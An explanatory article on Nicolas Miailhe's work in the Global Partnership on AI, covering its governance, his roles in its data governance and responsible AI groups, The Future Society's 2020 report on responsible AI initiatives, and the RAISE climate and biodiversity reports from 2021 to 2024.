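# Nicolas Miailhe's work within the Global Partnership on AI

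## What the Global Partnership on AI was, and the roles Miailhe held in it

Nicolas Miailhe is an AI policy specialist who co-founded The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, in 2014. Between 2020 and 2024 he worked in and for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body in which governments and outside experts cooperated on the responsible use of AI. He belonged to its working group on data governance. His think tank wrote the first report that GPAI's working group on responsible AI commissioned, and he then co-led that group's project on climate and biodiversity. According to one biography, he also represented civil society on GPAI's steering committee.

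Miailhe started The Future Society at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government, where he took one of his degrees, and ran it for a decade, according to *Nicolas Miailhe*, a profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He now heads PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that evaluates advanced AI models. Before GPAI existed, the OECD invited him into the expert group that developed the OECD AI Principles, the 2019 standard on trustworthy AI on which GPAI's work is based, according to a second OECD page titled *Nicolas Miailhe*. That page, a speaker biography for a 2022 event, also mentions teaching at Sciences Po in Paris.

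### How GPAI worked

Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron proposed GPAI in 2018, and it took shape during the Canadian and French G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019, as Joanna Shields, who chaired GPAI's experts, recalled in its *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022. GPAI formally launched on 15 June 2020. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists fifteen founding members: the European Union, the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined at the first summit that December, and by late 2022 Shields counted 25 members.

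*An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*, by Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila (2020), describes GPAI's mission as supporting AI "based on human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, and economic growth". The same sentence commits GPAI to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which its working groups used to set priorities. GPAI's experts were meant to do applied research and run pilot projects, while the OECD continued to make policy recommendations.

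A Council of member governments set GPAI's direction and decided every major question, including who could join, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers met in the Council once a year, and officials met more often in an executive version of it, as a speaker explained at *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Below the Council, an elected Steering Committee of five governments and six non-government members drew up work plans, set up working groups and guided the secretariat.

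Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States took the government seats on the first Steering Committee, in December 2020. The French AI news site ActuIA also published the names of the six other members. Shields had a seat as chair of the experts' plenary, and the other five seats went to science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. Carly Kind was the first to hold the civil society seat, the one relevant to Miailhe.

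The experts made up the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which worked in four groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two Centres of Expertise supported them. CEIMIA, in Montréal, served the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, at the French computing institute Inria, served the other two. The OECD hosted the secretariat, but GPAI remained separate until the two merged their AI work in July 2024.

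Each year, a working group would collect project ideas in the first months, take them to the Steering Committee and the Council, and present results at the next summit. The summits were held in Montréal in 2020, Paris in 2021 and Tokyo in 2022. Projects had little funding. The co-chairs of the data governance group described CEIMIA's contribution to their projects as "seed funding", which the British government's Office for AI then added to.

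GPAI's member governments named most of the experts. In 2020 the founding members designated them, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, recommended a few more. By January 2022 experts could also nominate themselves, and both Montréal groups welcomed their first self-nominated experts that month. All experts acted "with full independence", according to the groups' annual reports. Observers also took part in the groups' activities but were not members. Some represented the OECD or UNESCO, while others, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, took part as individual specialists.

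The experts' independence also meant that no government had to act on their reports. Each report opened with a notice that it gave the experts' own opinions and not those of GPAI, the OECD or the member governments. The 2022 annual report asked governments to "consider" which projects they might like to adopt, and Shields urged them in her foreword to turn the research into practical action. After two and a half years, the experts' main request to the governments was for a closer working relationship.

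### The responsible AI working group

Canada and France invited Bengio and Chatila to co-chair the responsible AI working group. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Mila institute in Montréal, and Chatila directed a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University. The group first met by video on 31 July 2020. In November 2020 it had 30 members in 17 countries and seven observers, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). Fourteen members had a technical background and sixteen came from the social and human sciences. Most worked in academia (63%), with 17% in private business, 13% in non-profit organisations and 7% in public bodies.

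A year later the group had 35 experts from 20 countries, and by November 2022 it had 64 from 25. Much of that growth came from absorbing a separate subgroup on pandemic response in early 2022, just as the self-nominated experts were arriving. By then Bengio had stepped down as co-chair but remained an expert, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montréal, led the group with Chatila.

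Growth did not broaden the group much. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) lists 65% of members under "science", 25% under civil society and 10% under industry. The categories differ from those of 2020, so the comparison is rough, but academics clearly still dominated and industry's share looks smaller. Both reports use the same sentence to promise a better balance "in coming months and years", and both give the share of women as 40%. The 2022 figure for women is unreliable, because the data governance group's report of the same month also gives 40% and at one point refers to observers of the wrong working group, which suggests that staff were filling in a template.

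### Miailhe's roles

Miailhe is not among the 30 members or seven observers in the responsible AI group's lists of November 2020. His link to that group was commercial at first, since it had hired his think tank, The Future Society, in September to write its first report. He was also a full member of the data governance group, listed in GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), published for the same summit, as "Nicolas Miailhe – The Future Society (France)". The report does not say when he joined, so it is unclear whether he was already a GPAI expert when The Future Society won the contract.

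The data governance group dealt with how organisations collect, share and delete the data that AI systems depend on. There is little record of what he did in it. GPAI's framework paper on data governance, the group's founding text, credits him and more than a dozen colleagues with input, so his own contribution is unclear. He led neither of the group's two projects in 2021. Neil Lawrence and Seongtak Oh led the one on data trusts (arrangements in which independent trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns), and Alison Gillwald and Dewey Murdick led the one on data justice. But GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* lists him as a full member in both its 2021 and 2022 editions. In 2022 he was also one of the group's four representatives on the advisory body for the annual report of all GPAI's experts.

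His more visible work was in the responsible AI group, where his formal status was lower. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists him as one of eleven observers. It also names him as co-lead, with Chatila, of the committee on climate change, whose ordinary members included Bengio and Virginia Dignum, and as an invited specialist on the social media committee. When the group presented its work at the Paris summit on 11 November 2021, he was one of five speakers on the programme that ActuIA published. A year later he was again an observer and a co-lead of the climate project, by then called Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment (RAISE).

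GPAI does not seem to have reserved project leadership for full members, even though this meant an observer could be in charge of them. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University, the third co-lead of RAISE in 2022, was not on the responsible AI group's list; she belonged to the group on innovation and commercialisation. Amir Banifatemi, an observer from 2020 to 2022, later co-chaired the responsible AI group.

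The OECD's speaker biography describes Miailhe as "an appointed expert" to GPAI, while the responsible AI group's reports list him as an observer. Both descriptions can be right, because he was an expert in a different GPAI group and only an observer in the responsible AI group, even though he led a project there.

| Date | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Head of The Future Society when it won the contract for the responsible AI group's first report | GPAI, responsible AI report, 2020; OECD profile |
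| November 2020 | Member of the data governance group, under "France" | GPAI, data governance report, 2020 |
| November 2021 | Member of the data governance group, under "France" | GPAI, data governance report, 2021 |
| November 2021 | Observer in the responsible AI group; co-lead of its climate committee; invited specialist on its social media committee | GPAI, responsible AI report, 2021 |
| 2022 (start and end unknown) | Civil society representative on the GPAI Steering Committee | OECD speaker biography |
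| November 2022 | Member of the data governance group, under "France" | GPAI, data governance report, 2022 |
| 2022 | Representative of the data governance group on the advisory body for the experts' annual report | GPAI, experts' annual report |
| November 2022 | Observer in the responsible AI group; co-lead of RAISE with Chatila and Tiedrich | GPAI, responsible AI report, 2022 |
| Up to the 2024 merger | "Co-Lead" in the responsible AI group | GPAI, last participant list |

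The last row comes from GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, a web page that GPAI stopped updating after it announced the merger with the OECD. By then the group's only remaining observers were OECD and UNESCO officials. Russell and several other outside specialists who had been observers in 2022 were now listed as "Expert". Miailhe had probably become an Expert too, but the page gives each person only one label, and his is "Co-Lead".

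The speaker biography is the only source for Miailhe's seat on the Steering Committee. Kind held the civil society seat in December 2020, so Miailhe must have succeeded her later, and according to the biography he held it by 2022. The timing matters because the responsible AI group agreed its 2022 projects with the Steering Committee, including the climate project he co-led. If he already had the seat then, he belonged to the body that approved the project's continuation. The dates that would show whether he did are missing.

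It is also unclear who appointed Miailhe. None of the lists names the government behind his appointment, and the OECD's biographies call him "appointed" without mentioning by whom. But the country in brackets after each name seems to record who put the expert forward, not simply where that person worked. In the 2020 data governance list, Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna has "EU" after her name, and Gillwald, who worked in South Africa, has "South Africa / UNESCO"; neither Austria nor South Africa belonged to GPAI at the time. On that reading, "France" after Miailhe's name means that the French government designated him. The responsible AI group's report of that month describes only two ways to join, designation by a founding member or recommendation by UNESCO. If the same rule held for data governance, France is much the most likely answer.

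They also do not state his term. The data governance group listed him as an expert in its reports for three successive summits, dated November 2020, 2021 and 2022. The group's co-chairs thanked six colleagues whose terms were to end with 2022, which shows that experts served fixed terms. Miailhe was not among the six, but this is little evidence that his term continued, because the thanks went only to people who had co-led the group's projects, and he had not.

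## The 2020 report on responsible AI initiatives

The responsible AI working group needed something to present at GPAI's December 2020 summit. On 25 August, its members decided on a review of existing efforts around the world to develop and use AI responsibly, so that they could look for gaps instead of duplicating them. The Future Society, a think tank, submitted the resulting report, *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem*, on 23 November 2020. The OECD's website now lists it with the date 18 May 2025.

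### Two contracts

Bengio and Chatila invited bids in a blog post that September. They wanted a catalogue of existing initiatives, an analysis of promising ones that could benefit from international cooperation, and recommendations for new ones. Nine bidders applied by the 20 September deadline. According to GPAI, Chatila and eight other volunteers from the group formed a project steering committee, judged the bids in two rounds and picked The Future Society on 28 September. The group's report doesn't include the contract price or the losing bidders' names.

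Work began with a meeting on 2 October, which left 52 days for the work. The Future Society credits a team of eight: Niki Iliadis as project manager, Miailhe as research director, three analysts and three advisers. The society does not record who wrote what. Miailhe's title implies that he was responsible for the method and the findings, but no specific passage or recommendation can safely be attributed to him.

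Bengio and Chatila wrote in their foreword that the think tank "acted independently from the working group". It also consulted the group constantly and collected more than 400 comments on shared documents. The steering committee met on 2 and 12 November to debate which recommendations to include. The client therefore had a say in the conclusions, and it is often hard to tell whether a proposal came from the think tank or the client.

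The group's pandemic response subgroup advertised a very similar contract, for a catalogue of AI tools against COVID-19, in the OECD's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response*. The Future Society won that contract too, on 5 October, against four other bidders, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020). The Future Society submitted both reports on the same day. The subgroup then asked its 21 members to score the recommendations from 1 to 5. Twelve or thirteen replied (the subgroup's report gives both numbers), and their scores produced three priorities, including an international framework for governing health data. The main group's report mentions no such vote. Nobody from The Future Society is named in the subgroup's report, so Miailhe's part in the second contract is unknown.

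### Building the catalogue

The Future Society defined an initiative broadly, as a deliberate attempt to create formal or informal mechanisms that affect how some people behave. Laws, guidelines, software tools and regular conferences all counted. The team started from three published inventories of AI ethics principles. It added material from the working group and from its own earlier mapping of the field, searched for initiatives in countries that were badly under-represented, and finally asked the group's members for suggestions. By 11 November it had collected 214 initiatives from 189 organisations or authors.

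Of these, 120 set out ethical principles, 117 offered ways to put principles into practice, such as audits and standards, and 52 applied AI to the Sustainable Development Goals. Some belonged to more than one category. On average, the first group started in April 2018, the second in November 2018 and the third in February 2019. The team took this as a sign that the field was moving from principles to practice. That may be right, but the search could have produced part of the pattern. It started from three inventories of principles, two of which came out in 2019, too early to include newer principles.

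Over 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America, while three (1.4%) came from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China accounted for only 19. Of these, 14 were applied projects and five were among the 179 initiatives on ethics or governance. If these counts reflect reality, poorer countries were using AI for social purposes under rules that others had written.

The team admitted that it was uncertain how far the catalogue reflected reality. It warned that the backgrounds of its staff and of the working group's members had probably influenced which regions were missing. Staff could read initiatives in eight languages, and the team named African, Arabic, Central and Eastern European and South-East Asian initiatives as significant gaps. The deadline left only a few days to update the catalogue before scoring began. These limits are serious because the report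 later uses the catalogue as evidence that the Global South is under-represented in responsible AI. That conclusion is plausible on other grounds, but a search with known gaps in Africa and South-East Asia is weak evidence that little is happening there.

### From 214 initiatives to 30

The team then scored the initiatives in two rounds. In the first, it gave each 0 to 5 points for its potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives and 0 to 5 for diversity and inclusiveness. It dropped those with fewer than 7 points out of 10, which left 64. In the second round, it scored these again on the same two criteria, using more indicators, and on two new ones, effectiveness (including alignment with the development goals and the OECD AI Principles) and maturity or potential for wider adoption. It kept the 35 that scored above 15 out of 20. Finally, it removed any initiative that was too similar to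 a higher-scoring one, which left 30.

According to the main text, "all 214" initiatives went through the first round, but a footnote gives the number as 207, the size of the catalogue on 22 October. The last seven probably arrived too late to be scored. The team presented a draft report to the working group on 27 October, five days after that count, so the detailed research on the 64 was either done very quickly or unfinished when members first saw results.

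Roughly 150 initiatives therefore dropped out before anyone had assessed whether they worked. A very effective national programme with a narrow audience could have failed the first round on scope alone. The second round also depended little on results. The team classified 15 of its 23 indicators as measures of resources or activities, six as measures of immediate outputs and two as measures of outcomes. One of those two was the initiative's category (ethics, governance or social good). The team explained that most of the initiatives were still under way and had no outcomes to measure yet. That is a fair reason, but it means the shortlisted projects were chosen mainly because they looked promising and suited GPAI, with little evidence of what they had achieved.

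The Future Society compared the scores from its two rounds and found a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It wrote that this "provides confidence in the validity of the preliminary scores", but the support is weak. The two sets of scores share about 13% of their variance, which is the square of the correlation. Some agreement was also built in, since half of the second-round score came from the same two criteria as the first-round score.

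In the team's favour, the correlation of 0.36 may be low partly because only the 64 survivors had both scores, and all of them had between 7 and 10 points in the first round. Cutting off the lower part of a range usually lowers a correlation. If first-round scores across the whole catalogue were twice as spread out as among the survivors, the standard statistical correction would raise 0.36 to about 0.61. The report doesn't give the actual spread, so nobody can make the correction properly.

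The main concern is that the first round may have rejected initiatives that would have done well in the second. Even a high correlation would not have resolved this. The team could have checked by putting a random sample of the rejected initiatives through the second round, but it doesn't report doing so.

The final 30 included the OECD AI Principles, a Finnish online course called Elements of AI with over 545,000 sign-ups, a New Zealand charter on government algorithms that 26 agencies had signed, and Open Kinyarwanda, a public collection of voice recordings in Rwanda's main language. Eleven were cross-regional, five came from Asia, four from Europe, three each from Latin America and North America, and two each from Africa and Oceania. This regional spread was far more balanced than the catalogue's, largely by design, because country of origin was one of the indicators for diversity. One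 of the two African entries was a drug-discovery programme run by Insilico Medicine, a company based in Hong Kong.

### Ties to the shortlist

Some of the people involved in the report had links to initiatives on its shortlist. The clearest case is Artificial Intelligence Against Modern Slavery, a project to analyse companies' statements about slavery in their supply chains. The appendix lists The Future Society as one of the project's four organisations, but the shorter description in the main text mentions only the other three. The project launched in June 2020 and was still a prototype, yet it passed a round in which maturity was one of four criteria. Several other new initiatives also passed, so its age alone does not suggest favouritism.

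It is less clear whether The Future Society helped to run the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a yearly meeting in Dubai, or only attended. In its entry on the meeting, The Future Society names the World Government Summit as the organiser and mentions itself, by its initials, only in a list of "key institutes" that took part. The entry also describes a team of four who co-produced the event, with backgrounds that include a think tank, but doesn't give their names or employers.

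Members of the steering committee also had ties to shortlisted initiatives. Francesca Rossi worked at IBM Research, and the shortlist includes AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source software for explaining the outputs of AI models. Catherine Régis was from the University of Montréal, the organisation behind the Montréal Declaration, which is also on the list. The working group's other members and observers included people from AI Commons, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the OECD and UNESCO, each of which had an initiative on the shortlist. At least eight of the 30 initiatives, including the Dubai roundtable, had a link to the authors or to the group that hired them.

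Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field, and it would have been odd to leave the OECD AI Principles off the list. Nothing suggests that Rossi or Régis scored their own institutions' projects, although the steering committee gave input on the design and use of the scoring method. The report's real failing is the lack of any rule on conflicts of interest or any record of someone stepping aside. It also omits the scores for individual initiatives, so outsiders can't check whether the linked ones scored unusually high. The team criticised another shortlisted project, a Beijing repository of AI projects, for a lack of transparency about its ratings.

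The last step, removing near-duplicates, left the most room for discretion. The report doesn't identify the five initiatives that the team dropped in this step. One ground for removal was sharing an organisation with another initiative, yet two programmes from the standards body of the engineering association IEEE stayed on the list.

The 30 profiles also depend heavily on what the initiatives told the team about themselves. Staff sent each initiative a questionnaire, and 25 replied. Some of the answers seem to have gone in almost unedited. The profile of one IEEE programme, for example, praises it as a pioneer for "an organization of our size". Many profiles list real difficulties, but their claims of success are best read as the initiatives' own.

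### Four areas and nine recommendations

The Future Society derived four areas for future action from the shortlist, with nine recommendations in total. The table lists these alongside the response in the working group's own report, published for the same summit.

| Area | Recommendations | Response of the working group, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Put resources into the most pressing global issues | 1. Build a systematic process for choosing issues. 2. Create a committee for each chosen issue. | "Especially pertinent"; four committees |
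| Design initiatives for impact | 3. Agree on common definitions and measurements among GPAI governments. 4. Develop a method for assessing impact. | Left out of the areas it highlighted |
| Strengthen the ecosystem | 5. Create a committee on governance. 6. Help initiatives to coordinate. 7. Help policymakers build the capacity to govern AI. | "Especially pertinent"; one committee |
| Champion diversity and inclusion | 8. Develop and spread good practices. 9. Form partnerships to collect input from marginalised groups and the Global South. | "Especially pertinent"; work planned for the longer term |

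For the first recommendation, the team proposed four factors. Impact meant whether there was a strong global need to address an issue, for instance because private companies had no incentive to. Urgency meant whether there was a window of opportunity and delay would be harmful. Feasibility meant whether AI could help safely and at a reasonable cost, and relevance meant whether an international body like GPAI was well placed to act. The team wanted the group's experts to repeat the exercise regularly, perhaps every year. But the team gave the factors no weights or thresholds, so two experts could apply them to the same issue and reach opposite conclusions.

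The second area was measurement. The team had found that many initiatives had no clear account of how their work would lead to results, and no agreed way to track progress. It proposed measuring at three levels: the AI system before release (its fairness or energy use, for example), the system in use (how many people its decisions affect, how serious its failures are), and the eventual effect on society, for which the UN already had 231 indicators. An assessment method would then turn these measures into audits and evaluations that governments could standardise.

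### What the group took up

Bengio and Chatila left this second area out when they picked the three that were "especially pertinent", and GPAI gives no reason for the omission. Parts of the area survived elsewhere, since the new governance committee could work on ways to certify and audit AI systems, and the climate committee could look at how to measure the environmental impact of machine learning. Both topics concern the behaviour of AI systems. The proposal to find out whether projects for social good achieve anything disappeared from the group's plans, although The Future Society's difficulty in measuring outcomes had just shown how much the field needed it.

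The committees were the report's most visible result. The Future Society proposed four on specific issues and a fifth on governance:

- The social media committee would study the targeting of users, tools to detect disinformation, and transparency about the algorithms that recommend content.
- The education committee would look at AI in teaching and at how to teach people about AI.
- The drug discovery committee would examine how AI could help to develop medicines that the market neglects, such as new antibiotics.
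- The climate and biodiversity committee would work on AI for climate action, AI's own environmental footprint and the loss of species.
- The governance committee would review ways to keep AI systems accountable and transparent, and promote the best ones among GPAI governments.

The working group set up all five committees, but both it and The Future Society deserve credit for them. The co-chairs raised the possibility of internal committees on 5 October, at the meeting where The Future Society first presented its work plan. The think tank had been working for three days and had no findings yet. On 8 November, two weeks before the final report arrived, the co-chairs invited members to join one of the five committees. GPAI attributes the choice of topics to "initial discussions" as well as The Future Society's preliminary recommendations, while the think tank's report describes the four specific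 issues as priorities that the working group had identified. The idea for the governance committee is the oldest. In their September blog post, before they had hired anyone, Bengio and Chatila listed certification, assessment and audit tools as a possible future project, in much the same words that the group later used for the committee's task.

It is also doubtful that anyone chose the topics through a systematic process, which was the report's first recommendation. The Future Society wrote that the four issues met its four factors, but it published no assessment of any of the issues. The group explained that these were themes its members "are interested in and are willing to explore". That was a practical way for volunteers with little funding to choose.

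After talks with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council, the group narrowed the work of its five committees to two priority projects for 2021, on the environment and on social media, as the co-chairs announced in the OECD's *GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group work in 2021* (2021). It pursued drug discovery together with the pandemic subgroup. Education and governance did not become projects that year, and GPAI described them in November 2021 as part of the group's "broader interests".

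The environmental project did follow The Future Society's proposal in one respect, by including biodiversity. In November 2020 the working group had assigned its committee only climate change. By mid-2021, with Miailhe as co-lead, biodiversity was back in the project's stated objective.

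## The climate and biodiversity project, 2021 to 2024

Miailhe led RAISE, the climate project, with Chatila and, by 2022, Tiedrich. The project published five reports between 2021 and 2024 and contributed to a sixth, by the OECD. Outside organisations did most of the writing, and the co-leads steered it.

### The 2021 report on climate change

The first report, *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), came from two non-profit organisations, the Centre for AI & Climate and Climate Change AI. According to the report, Miailhe and Chatila led the steering group that oversaw the writing. They also signed the foreword, so it is better evidence of Miailhe's own views than the main text.

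The seven authors started from their own earlier research, drafted a set of key points and presented them to 50 experts at a workshop. They then revised the draft repeatedly after comments from GPAI's groups. They found case studies through an open call, then filtered the results and added others themselves, favouring technology that was close to use. One describes software by the engineering firm Arup that cuts the energy use of buildings in Hong Kong and elsewhere by 10–30%. Because the cases were hand-picked, they are evidence that AI can help but not of how often it does. The main obstacle in Arup's case was owners' delay in refurbishing buildings so that the software could control them, not the AI itself.

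The report contains 48 recommendations to governments. Among them are these:

- Set up data task forces in the sectors that matter most for the climate.
- Stop directly funding AI that works against climate goals, such as tools for finding oil and gas.
- Buy AI and computing services only from companies with a net-zero target for all their emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers.

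The last of these would use governments' buying power to press companies further down the supply chain, because each supplier would have to ask its own suppliers for a target too. It also addresses a loophole that lets a company count emissions from computing power it rents from a cloud provider as indirect. Companies often give indirect emissions a lower priority.

In the foreword, Chatila and Miailhe based their case for public money on a market failure. Polluters don't pay the full cost of their emissions, so companies have too little reason to develop technology that reduces them, including AI. They concluded that governments must support AI for the climate directly. This conclusion only partly follows, because a higher carbon price would address the same failure without favouring any technology. They also didn't explain why AI deserves dedicated money more than, for example, better insulation.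 Clutton-Brock and colleagues were more careful in the main text, where they asked governments to choose projects for their effect on the climate rather than the technology involved.

The foreword warns against "techno-solutionism" and against exaggerating what AI can do. It also points out that poorer countries could lose twice, from climate change and from a loss of control as digital technology shifts power elsewhere. When the report came out at the COP26 climate summit on 8 November 2021, Miailhe called for ways to use AI for the environment that uphold "the best from our social and democratic values", in Climate Change AI's press release *Climate Change and AI* (2021).

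Chatila and Miailhe admitted that the report was "not a delivery plan". It did not specify who would carry out the 48 recommendations or in what order. The OECD's *A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021), a summary published for the summit, promised that GPAI would follow up with a framework for measuring progress and extend the work to biodiversity.

### The footprint of AI, direct and indirect

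Clutton-Brock and colleagues had asked for standard ways to assess AI's effect on emissions, and in 2022 RAISE worked on this with the OECD. The OECD's secretariat prepared *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) in consultation with its expert group on computing and climate and with experts from GPAI's responsible AI group. An OECD committee on digital policy approved the report that September, which gave it firmer official standing than RAISE's other reports, which expressed only the opinions of the experts involved.

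Miailhe was again credited as co-lead of RAISE, which counted the report among its three projects for 2022. He is not among the five people GPAI lists under the OECD expert group that RAISE consulted, and he may have had little to do with the text.

The report divides AI's environmental effects into direct and indirect ones. Direct effects come from making, transporting, running and disposing of computing equipment. They are mostly harmful, since each stage uses energy, water or raw materials. Indirect effects come from the changes that AI applications cause elsewhere, and can be helpful or harmful. For example, AI may cut emissions by helping to balance an electricity grid, or raise them by encouraging people to consume more.

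An example with invented figures shows how direct effects add up. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 chips, each drawing one kilowatt, including cooling. The chips use 720,000 kilowatt-hours, which causes 288 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, or 36 tonnes on a much cleaner grid that emits 0.05 kg. Now suppose that making, moving and scrapping the equipment emits 600 tonnes. Spread over a five-year working life, that is 10 tonnes a month, or about 3% of the total on the dirtier grid and 22% on the cleaner one. As electricity gets cleaner, a measurement that covers only energy use therefore leaves out a growing share of the emissions.

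Self-driving cars, an example from the 2021 report, show why indirect effects are harder to measure. If AI driving cuts fuel use per kilometre by 10% but people travel 20% further because driving has become easier, total fuel use rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If they travel only 5% further, it falls by 5.5%. The effect on the climate depends on how people respond, which measurements of a data centre's energy use don't capture.

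The OECD identified five gaps in measurement:

1. There are no agreed standards for measuring the sustainability of AI.
2. Too little data exists on the environmental effects of AI computing and applications.
3. It is hard to separate AI's share of computing from everything else that runs on the same equipment.
4. Measurement needs to go beyond greenhouse gases and the energy that equipment uses while running.
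5. Environmental transparency and equity need to improve everywhere.

The fifth is more a political goal than a gap in measurement, and it is hard to say what would count as closing it. The other four reinforce one another. Without a standard, for instance, nobody can compare the figures that companies do publish.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues had also argued in 2021 that people tend to concentrate on the emissions from computing because these are easier to measure, although AI's applications may well do more harm. They added that some companies may welcome this focus, because it draws attention to efficient data centres and away from uses of their AI such as extracting oil.

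### The biodiversity report

The next report, GPAI's *Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), had less research to build on because people understood AI's role in conservation much less well than its role in climate action. RAISE worked on it with the conservation group WWF, Oxford University, Saint Joseph University of Beirut and Radiance, the firm that Clutton-Brock had represented in 2021. Clutton-Brock is listed first among the seven "collaborators" on the project page, CEIMIA's *Artificial intelligence for biodiversity preservation*. The page names Miailhe as a co-lead and lists a separate steering committee of five, including the computer scientist Tanya Berger-Wolf.

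The team reviewed existing projects, looked for gaps and obstacles, and drafted a plan for the field. It found that most projects used AI to do familiar conservation work on a larger scale, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras or spotting fishing trawlers and illegal logging. According to GPAI's summary of the draft, this was useful but would not be enough, because governments gave biodiversity too little priority. In the draft, the team also proposed using AI to expose the financial and political causes of biodiversity loss, while accepting that AI could play only a supporting role.

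Berger-Wolf presented the main recommendations at a RAISE workshop the following year. They included:

- an international task force to collect data on what drives biodiversity loss;
- a global network of laboratories where AI specialists would work with policymakers and conservationists;
- more money from governments and international funds for shared digital infrastructure.

Berger-Wolf also called for more open biodiversity data, but warned that data about protected areas and species could leak. A map of where rare animals live can help poachers as well as biologists. The proposed solution was to use technology that protects sensitive data and to work more closely with local communities, who have rights over the data and often know the most about the threats.

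### The net-zero guides

RAISE also planned four guides to help companies use AI to reach net-zero emissions, one each for energy, transport, agriculture and foundation industries. Foundation industries produce basic materials such as steel and cement. GPAI put energy first because electricity companies urgently wanted to save power, and it promised the other three guides within months of its November 2022 summit.

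Only the electricity guide was published separately, in December 2022. A year later, GPAI already listed "AI readiness guidance booklets" for all four sectors among RAISE's publications. But GPAI's archive of reports contains no separate guide for transport, agriculture or foundation industries, and CEIMIA's *Artificial intelligence for net zero industries* mentions only the electricity guide as published, describing it as the first of a series. Guidance for the other three sectors appeared in a combined guide in 2024.

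The electricity guide credits Miailhe more specifically than the biodiversity work does. *AI for Net Zero Electricity* (Clutton-Brock and Witherspoon, 2022) names him as a co-lead and as one of three experts who supervised the writing. Sims Witherspoon worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Three people from Radiance supported the two authors.

Companies use the guide to assess themselves, giving themselves 1 to 5 points on each of five themes: spotting opportunities for AI, skilled people, data, digital infrastructure and responsible governance. On the first theme, a company that never considers AI gets 1 point. One that can check up to a quarter of its business problems for possible uses gets 3, one that can check at least half gets 4, and one that can check them all gets 5. A company reaches an overall level, from "AI Unaware" to "AI Practitioner", only if it scores high enough on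 every theme, which is sensible because excellent computers are of little use without data.

Much of the advice would suit any company that buys software. Clutton-Brock and Witherspoon recommend training managers in AI, starting with projects that aren't critical to safety, and writing contracts that let suppliers keep updating their systems. They also tell companies to consider how much a project could reduce emissions, but this doesn't count towards the score for spotting opportunities. A company could therefore get full marks in that category for using AI to sell more gas.

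### The 2023 workshop

GPAI expected its projects to define a problem in their first year, study it in their second and turn to practical work in their third. For 2023, RAISE had planned working prototypes, a framework for responsible AI in environmental work and a series of workshops with member governments. GPAI's archive lists only one RAISE publication for that year, a report on a four-hour online workshop.

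The workshop took place on 4 August 2023. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment* (2023), 37 organisations took part, including the UN's expert panels on climate and biodiversity, IBM and The Future Society. Miailhe and the other co-leads opened by presenting RAISE, and five invited speakers followed. Participants then split into two groups, one on international cooperation and one on practical action. In September Miailhe gave a similar overview at a conference in Geneva (Miailhe, *GPAI Project RAISE*, 2023).

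Participants said that small institutions often did useful work that nobody elsewhere knew about, and suggested that GPAI create a directory. They also wanted local and indigenous communities to contribute knowledge without losing control of their data. Much of the discussion was about measurement. Like the OECD, participants found it unclear what to measure and what baseline to use.

RAISE decided to add a strand of work in 2024 on measurement standards that go beyond energy and carbon. It also planned to work more closely with the UN's biodiversity panel. GPAI's archive contains no report from either effort, and the only RAISE publication it lists for 2024 is the combined net-zero guide.

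### The 2024 guide and Miailhe's role

*AI for Net Zero* (Clutton-Brock and Witherspoon, 2024), dated September 2024, still lists Miailhe as a co-lead, alongside Chatila and Tiedrich. It misspells his surname as "Mailhe" but gives his new job as head of PRISM Eval, so someone had updated the entry since 2023. Chatila and Tiedrich have the asterisk that marks GPAI experts and he doesn't, which could reflect a change in his status or another mistake. Unlike the electricity guide, this one doesn't credit him with supervising the writing, and how much he contributed is unknown.

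The new guide is largely the electricity guide with the references to electricity removed. It keeps the five themes and adds short case studies of the four sectors, each with a list of AI suppliers. The editing was careless. The final score sheet is still titled "AI Electricity Readiness Assessment", and the list of agricultural suppliers appears under a heading about electricity.

In 2022 the authors told companies to check that a project could grow enough to deliver the expected cut in emissions, and made plans for growth a condition of the top two scores for spotting opportunities. In 2024 they weakened the advice by dropping both the check and the condition.

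The score sheet is also confusing because it has companies add up their points, although the introduction requires a minimum on every theme. A company with four 5s and a 1 gets 21 points and a company with five 4s gets 20, but the second company is more ready under the rule in the introduction.

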